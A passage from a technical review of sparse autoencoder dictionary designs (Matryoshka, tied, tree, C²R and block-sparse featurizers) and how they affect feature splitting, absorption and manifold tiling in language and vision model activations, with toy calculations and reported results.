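Finally, a projection can show a circle even when the underlying categories are separate. Suppose each day has a fixed vector of length 1, and the dot product of two days' vectors is 0.6 if they are neighbours, 0.3 if they are two days apart and 0.1 if they are three apart. The first two principal components then place the seven days exactly on a circle, in calendar order, and account for 72% of the variance between them. The only assumption is that days closer together in the week have more similar vectors, which could happen just because texts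 mention them in similar contexts. Gupta and colleagues cite research in which correlations in the training data produced such circles.

Weekdays may also be an unusually discrete case, since English has seven names for them and none for the points in between. A negative result for weekdays is weak evidence about temperature or colour, which can take almost any value in real inputs. Gupta and colleagues leave continuously varying concepts such as colour to future work.

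## Retraining the dictionary under a different assumption

The tests so far analyze a dictionary without changing it. Researchers can also change its design to remove one possible reason for splitting, train it again on the same activations, and check whether the split is still there. If the gaps in a general latent disappear once absorption no longer lowers the loss, absorption probably caused them. If a single unit replaces a dozen temperature latents once units can have several dimensions, tiling becomes a more likely explanation. But a new design usually changes more than one thing, which makes the results harder to interpret.

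### Dictionaries inside dictionaries

The best-known design for hierarchies is the Matryoshka dictionary, named after Russian nesting dolls. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put the latents in a fixed order. The first few have to reconstruct the input on their own, then a longer initial stretch (a prefix) has to do the same, and so on up to the full dictionary. With $\mathcal{M}$ for the set of prefix lengths, the loss is

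$$\sum_{m\in\mathcal M}\Big\lVert x-b_{\mathrm{dec}}-\sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\,d_i\Big\rVert^2$$

plus a term that keeps latents from dying. A sparsity rule such as BatchTopK still limits how many latents fire.

To see why this discourages absorption, take a parent direction $p$ and a child direction $c$, both of length 1 and at right angles. Suppose the parent's latent is in the first prefix and the child's latent joins only in the second. On the input $p+c$, the costs are:

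| | Error of first prefix | Error of second prefix | Active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate latents | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Absorption | 2 | 0 | 1 |

An ordinary dictionary's loss includes only the error in the third column, so absorption uses one fewer active latent without increasing the error. In the Matryoshka dictionary, an inactive parent latent leaves the first prefix with nothing to reconstruct the input from, which adds 1 to the loss. This penalty applies only if a prefix ends between the parent and child latents. If both are first included in the same prefix, no term in the loss measures reconstruction with the parent but without the child, so absorption again adds no error.

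Bussmann and colleagues tested the design on toy data with 20 features arranged in a tree. The parent latents of an ordinary dictionary stopped firing when a child feature was present, while those of the Matryoshka dictionary kept firing. They saw a similar difference in a small model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 latents, one latent fired on "she", "girl" and female names. With 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka dictionary of 25,000 latents also had a "Lily" latent, but its general latent still fired on the name.

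The dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B had 65,536 latents and were trained on layer 12, with prefixes ending at 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. At an L0 of 40, the first-letter absorption rate was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK. Each letter needed one latent on average, compared with three for BatchTopK. Reconstruction was slightly worse (70% of the variance explained instead of 72%), and training took about 50% longer.

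The improvement may not hold everywhere, since a design of this kind had more absorption than TopK in Dalili and Mahdavi's GPT-2 experiments.

Another problem is that a narrow dictionary doesn't necessarily learn clean parent latents. *Broken Latents*, a post from the group that discovered absorption, tests the extreme case of a dictionary with a single latent. The parent occurs on 30% of inputs, and each of its two children occurs on 40% of those inputs. The latent learned a mixture of the parent and both children. This makes sense because the average input containing the parent is $p + 0.4c_1 + 0.4c_2$, so a latent pointing roughly in that direction reconstructs more of the input than a latent pointing along $p$.

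If the first prefix of a Matryoshka dictionary learns such a mixture, later latents have to correct it. When only the first child is present, the remainder is about $0.6c_1 - 0.4c_2$, so that child's latent would contain a negative share of its sibling. The general latent would have no gaps and the absorption score would look good, but neither latent would match a feature. *Broken Latents* adds that the problem should be milder if the parent occurs alone much more often than with any one child. The latents in Bussmann and colleagues' toy tree did contain only small traces of other features.

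### Tying the encoder to the decoder

Absorption requires a parent latent whose encoder direction has a negative component along the child feature's direction, which keeps the latent off when the child is present, and whose decoder direction has no such component. A tied dictionary rules this out by using the same vector for both. If the parent latent's decoder direction is the unit vector $p$, and the child's direction $c$ is orthogonal to it, then the latent's response to $p+c$ is $p\cdot(p+c)=1$, so it has to fire.

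In the toy model with four features and four latents, tying the encoder and decoder weights removed absorption completely. Tying also helped when there were more latents than features. With eight latents for four independent features, an untied dictionary learned a duplicate latent, as well as a composite latent for two features that happened to occur together. The tied dictionary learned the four features, and its other four latents died.

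Tying was not enough, however, when the dictionary had fewer latents than features. *Broken Latents* describes a tied dictionary with five latents for 20 features, where two latents represented children of a parent that had no latent of its own. Each child latent included part of the parent's direction and a negative component of the other child's. It fired strongly when its own feature was present and weakly when the parent occurred without it, so its activations had several separate peaks. An extra penalty on weak activations fixed this in the toy model.

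In Gemma 2 2B, tied dictionaries still showed signs of absorption or something like it, and the group struggled to make the extra penalty work on real models. A split that remains after tying may therefore be due to a hierarchy among features. Nobody knows how many features a language model has, and a dictionary with too few latents would have latents that mix features even with a tied encoder.

### Building in a tree

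A Matryoshka dictionary has an order but doesn't specify which latent is whose parent. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, assign every latent either to a parent in an earlier level or to an imaginary root that is always on. A gate then prevents a child from firing without its parent:

$$f^*_{\text{child}}(x)=\begin{cases} f_{\text{child}}(x) & \text{if } f^*_{\text{parent}}(x)>0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

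The loss sums the reconstruction errors after each level, as in a Matryoshka dictionary. The training procedure periodically moves dead latents to parents with a large accumulated error, where they are more likely to be useful.

The gate makes absorption impossible between a child and its assigned parent, since the child can't fire when the parent is inactive. A "short" latent assigned to a different parent could still absorb "starts with S". On layer 5 of GPT-2 Small, with 24,576 latents and L0 values from 32 to 80, Cao and colleagues found that tree and Matryoshka dictionaries scored similarly on splitting and absorption, and that both did better than TopK.

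They also show that a latent can fire wherever another does without being its parent. In one of their own dictionaries, a latent for times such as "today" and "morning" fired weakly wherever another latent fired on "Republican" and "Democrat". The political latent would count as a child of the time latent if firing patterns were the only test. They therefore add a *reconstruction condition*, which the political latent fails. They train a linear probe to recognise the inputs on which the child fires, and require the decoder directions of both parent and child to align with the probe's.

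The tree doesn't guarantee this alignment. According to Cao and colleagues' analysis, the loss can make parent and child both contribute to the child's concept, but it can also make the parent learn that concept by itself. They acknowledge that some assigned pairs violate the condition and that the rigid structure leaves many latents dead. Still, far more pairs satisfied the condition than in the other dictionaries they tested.

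A third hierarchical design gave different results on toy data and on a real model. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) uses matching pursuit, which selects latents one at a time, each to fit what the earlier ones left unexplained. Cao and colleagues credit the method with recovering a toy hierarchy that Matryoshka dictionaries could not fully reconstruct. In their GPT-2 tests, matching pursuit had the best reconstruction of all the methods, but more splitting and absorption than plain TopK.

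### Penalising similar latents across a batch

Cross-sample consistency regularisation, or C²R, has no levels. It adds a penalty to an existing design such as BatchTopK. For latent $i$, let $Z_i$ be the list of its activations over a batch of inputs, $j(i)$ the latent with the most similar decoder direction, and $\rho_i$ their cosine similarity, or zero if that is negative. With $N$ latents, the penalty is

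$$\frac1N\sum_i \rho_i^2\,\big(\lVert Z_i\rVert_2+\lVert Z_{j(i)}\rVert_2\big)$$

*C2R* argues that splitting and absorption share a root cause. Ordinary sparsity rules apply to each input separately, so nothing makes a dictionary use the same latent for the same concept on different inputs. The length of $Z_i$, by contrast, depends on the whole batch.

The toy hierarchy shows how this works. Take 100 inputs, 25 with the parent and five of those with the child as well, all at strength 1. Absorption can be partial, as before:

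| | Separate | One-third absorbed | Fully absorbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of activations (L1) | 30 | 28.6 | 27.1 |
| Sum of the two lengths | 7.24 | 7.07 | 7.63 |
| Squared cosine, $\rho^2$ | 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Lengths times squared cosine | 0 | 0.71 | 3.82 |

L1 favours full absorption. The lengths penalise full absorption more than none, but on their own they would put the optimum at one third. (The paper's guarantee likewise applies only above a certain degree of absorption, which 88.1% of absorption pairs in the trained dictionaries exceeded.) The cosine, which is zero when the two directions are at right angles, brings the optimum to zero in this example. The penalty thus works largely by pushing similar directions apart.

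This matters for the claim about a root cause, because an earlier design called OrtSAE penalises cosine similarity directly, without comparing activations across inputs. The results for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents, an L0 of 100 and five seeds, were:

| | Absorption | Latents per letter | Average highest cosine | Output preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 ± 0.024 | 1.10 ± 0.07 | 0.333 | 0.9621 |
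| Matryoshka | 0.036 ± 0.007 | 1.07 ± 0.04 | 0.187 | 0.9597 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 ± 0.020 | 1.06 ± 0.02 | 0.104 | 0.9615 |
| C²R | 0.066 ± 0.019 | 1.04 ± 0.02 | 0.099 | 0.9628 |

The last column measures how well the reconstruction preserves the model's output probabilities (1 is perfect), and the ranges are 95% confidence intervals. C²R clearly reduces absorption compared with BatchTopK. Its interval overlaps OrtSAE's, so this comparison is only weak evidence that consistency across inputs is what helps. In a separate run, C²R without the cosine factor still lowered absorption, to 0.05, but the output score fell to 0.84.

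Matryoshka had the least absorption here, although the paper's text reports that C²R did. The same discrepancy occurs for Llama 3 8B, where the rates were 0.035 for Matryoshka and 0.041 for C²R. On Qwen3-8B, C²R did have the lowest rate, but even BatchTopK's was below 0.01. The splitting scores are hardly informative because there was so little splitting to remove. A drop from 1.12 to 1.04 latents per letter means two fewer latents across all 26 letters.

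### Replacing directions with subspaces

None of these designs changes the assumption that a latent adds a single direction. Two designs from 2026 do, by giving each unit a small group, or *block*, of directions. A block $g$ has $b$ coordinates $z_g$, and the reconstruction is

$$\hat x=\sum_{g\in S} z_g D_g$$

where the rows of $D_g$ are the block's directions and $S$ is the set of active blocks. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, call such dictionaries block-sparse featurizers and describe three versions. The simplest activates the $k$ blocks with the greatest length $\lVert z_g\rVert_2$. The "Grassmannian" version does the same, but makes the directions within a block perpendicular and ties the encoder to the decoder. Both minimise only the squared error. The "Group Lasso" version shrinks each block's length, switches off blocks whose length falls to zero, and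 adds a penalty $\lambda\sum_g\lVert z_g\rVert_2$.

The length of a block's activation vector doesn't change when the axes within the block rotate, so it measures how strongly a concept is present, while the coordinates describe the concept's value. For a circle of radius 1, a two-dimensional block has length 1 at every point. Ordinary latents can only approach this minimum by tiling the circle more finely, but the block already reaches it, so tiling no longer reduces the sparsity penalty.

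The other design is SASA (Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders) by Dalili and Mahdavi. It activates a fixed number of groups on each input and adds a nuclear-norm penalty. This penalty sums the singular values of a matrix, which discourages a group from using more dimensions than necessary. They prove that if a group has at least as many dimensions as the feature, representing the feature with a single group minimises the loss. This solution is unique except for the choice of group and a rotation of its axes.

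#### Synthetic manifolds

Dalili and Mahdavi found that SASA needed only one group each for the circle, sphere and helix. Ordinary dictionaries with the same total number of directions had spread each shape over many latents.

Fel and colleagues set a harder task, with inputs that each combine several factors, some of them single directions and others manifolds such as circles, spheres and tori. They matched each factor to one block and measured how much of the factor's variance that block reconstructed:

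| | Variance explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| Best achievable | 0.99 |
| Three block-sparse versions | 0.93–0.97 |
| SMixAE | 0.71 |
| TopK, one direction per latent | 0.53 |
| MFA | 0.38 |

Fel, Kowal and Byun explain in an accompanying post, *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, that the ordinary dictionary could use its best $g$ directions against one block of size $g$. This is generous to the ordinary dictionary in one sense, but a dictionary that tiles a circle with 24 latents will still score badly if only two or three count. The 0.53 therefore measures how scattered the representation is, and the full dictionary may still contain the whole manifold.

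SMixAE and MFA also have multi-dimensional units, so dimension alone isn't enough. MFA assumes that each input comes from one component rather than a sum of several. When Fel and colleagues summed its components, its score rose to 0.88. SMixAE's score rose to 0.85 when they allowed negative coordinates and selected blocks by length. Allowing negative values is separate from grouping directions, and it would also help an ordinary dictionary, because two signed latents can span a plane that takes at least three non-negative ones.

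#### Real activations

The clearest real case is the curve detectors of the image classifier InceptionV1. Individual neurons and ordinary latents each respond to a narrow range of orientations. Fel and colleagues trained a Grassmannian dictionary with 16-dimensional blocks and showed the model synthetic curves at all angles. A single block was active at every angle, and its contribution traced a closed curve. The researchers split this curve into components that go around once, twice and three times per full turn of the stimulus, which accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance, respectively.

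Orientation is known to be continuous and the researchers could vary it freely, so this is good evidence that the separate latents were tiles. Block size also matters, because the three components need two dimensions each, or six in total. A three-dimensional block could hold the first component and half of the second, about 68% of the variance, and the rest would have to go to other blocks. That would resemble the two-block splits in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*.

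For the vision model DINOv3, where the true features are unknown, Fel and colleagues compared how many bits each dictionary needs to describe an activation to a given accuracy. Blocks save bits mainly because the description lists fewer active units. Identifying 30 active directions out of 32,768 takes about 342 bits, while identifying 10 active blocks out of roughly 10,900, each with three directions, takes about 112. The shortest descriptions came from blocks with two to four dimensions. Even when blocks could use 16 dimensions, they effectively used about three.

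This is evidence that the directions come in groups, but not that the groups are manifolds. Three separate features that often occur together would also have a shorter description as one block. Three perpendicular features that occur one at a time, equally often and equally strongly, would spread across three dimensions as evenly as a sphere does.

In language models, the evidence is mostly scores. Dalili and Mahdavi report that SASA reduced splitting and absorption on GPT-2 and Mistral 7B with about half as much training data. SASA is the multi-dimensional design from the earlier comparison of absorption across ten families of concepts. That comparison couldn't show whether SASA's lower scores came from less tiling.

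### What a vanished split implies

Blocks can hide a hierarchy. Three exclusive children with directions $p+c_1$, $p+c_2$ and $p+c_3$ span three dimensions, so a block of that size reconstructs all of them perfectly. If their latents merge into one block, they may still be three separate sub-concepts. Larger families are easier to tell apart by varying the block size. The table compares eight children with a circle that has a shared direction, where the shared and individual parts have equal length:

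| Block dimensions | Eight exclusive children | Circle with a shared direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 50% |
| 2 | 63% | 75% |
| 3 | 69% | 100% |
| 8 | 100% | 100% |

Each percentage is the largest share of variance (measured from the origin) that one block could explain. A sharp levelling-off after a few dimensions suggests a low-dimensional object. It doesn't show that the object is continuous, because eight separate points around the circle would give the same column as the full circle. To test for continuity, a researcher has to check whether the coordinates inside the block form clusters or a continuous curve, with the precautions described for raw activations.

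Blocks can absorb as well. If a child's block has a spare dimension, that dimension can represent the parent's direction, and the parent's own block can stay inactive. On $p+c$, one active block of length 1.41 then replaces two of length 1. Unlike a composite latent, a two-dimensional block also has no error when the strengths of parent and child vary separately. Training may therefore favor absorption between blocks even more than absorption between latents, unless a penalty on rank prevents it.

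Hierarchical designs have the opposite weakness, because they can make a continuous variable look like a family of sub-concepts. If every temperature has a shared direction, the first prefix of a Matryoshka dictionary can learn a general temperature latent, and later latents can tile the scale. This produces a parent without gaps and a set of narrower latents, as sub-concepts like algebra and geometry would. Cao and colleagues found that sibling latents in their trees fired together less than 3% of the time, but tiles would rarely fire together either. Bhalla and colleagues found diluted manifolds in Llama-3.1-8B using several designs, including Matryoshka dictionaries, but the published curve averages over designs, so it doesn't show whether nesting reduced the dilution.

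C²R could reduce the number of tiles without capturing the manifold. Its penalty pushes neighbouring tiles apart because they have high cosine similarity. A dictionary with fewer, more widely spaced tiles would have a better splitting score but a larger error on that concept, and averaging the error over all activations might hide the increase. *C2R* warns that the method may also suppress distinct features whose directions are moderately similar.

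For the same reason, its claim of a single root cause is too broad. Its proof concerns one feature direction and a perpendicular remainder, so it does not cover features with several dimensions. Dalili and Mahdavi's proofs cover one multi-dimensional feature without parents or children, and each explanation holds in its own setting. The covering argument also holds for any training loss, so no consistency penalty can remove the need for many directions when too few can be active at once.

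Some of the change may have nothing to do with structure. Grouping 24,000 directions in threes leaves 8,000 units, and an ordinary dictionary of 8,000 latents would probably split features less too. A fair comparison therefore needs two ordinary dictionaries, one with 24,000 latents and one with 8,000, as well as several training seeds. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* notes that nesting doesn't guarantee the same features across training runs or sparsity levels, so a split could vanish in one run by chance. For tree dictionaries, a useful control is to assign parents at random and keep them fixed. If the split disappears there too, its disappearance under the learned tree isn't evidence for that tree.

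### An experiment with both structures

The decisive comparison would train hierarchical and block dictionaries on the same artificial data, containing known hierarchies and known manifolds. The concepts should be equally frequent and equally strong, so that a dictionary doesn't treat them differently for those reasons. If training finds the arrangements that the losses favour, the results should look like this:

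| True structure | Ordinary dictionary | Matryoshka | Blocks of three dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent with eight exclusive children | Composites, or a general latent with gaps | General latent plus eight children | Several blocks |
| Parent with three exclusive children | Composites, or a general latent with gaps | General latent plus three children | Possibly one block |
| Circle with a shared direction | Tiles | General latent plus tiles | One block, filled evenly |
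| Eight separate points on that circle | Eight latents | General latent plus eight latents | One block with eight clusters |

Retraining with nested prefixes can show that gaps in a general latent came from the sparsity rule. It can't show whether the narrower latents are sub-concepts or tiles, because the Matryoshka column has the same form in every row. Retraining with blocks distinguishes most of the rows, provided the researcher varies the block size and examines the points inside each block. The experiment should also include a manifold inside a hierarchy, such as a continuous map of places within each country, because real activations would add this difficulty.

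Separate experiments cover parts of this comparison. Bussmann and colleagues compared Matryoshka with an ordinary dictionary on a known tree of discrete features. Fel and colleagues ran a recovery test that compared block designs with TopK, SMixAE and MFA on known manifolds and single directions. Their scores can't be combined, because the first test measures whether a parent latent keeps firing and the second measures how much of a manifold a single block reconstructs. A joint experiment would have to apply both measures to every dictionary and record how often a block merges features that are separate in the generated data.
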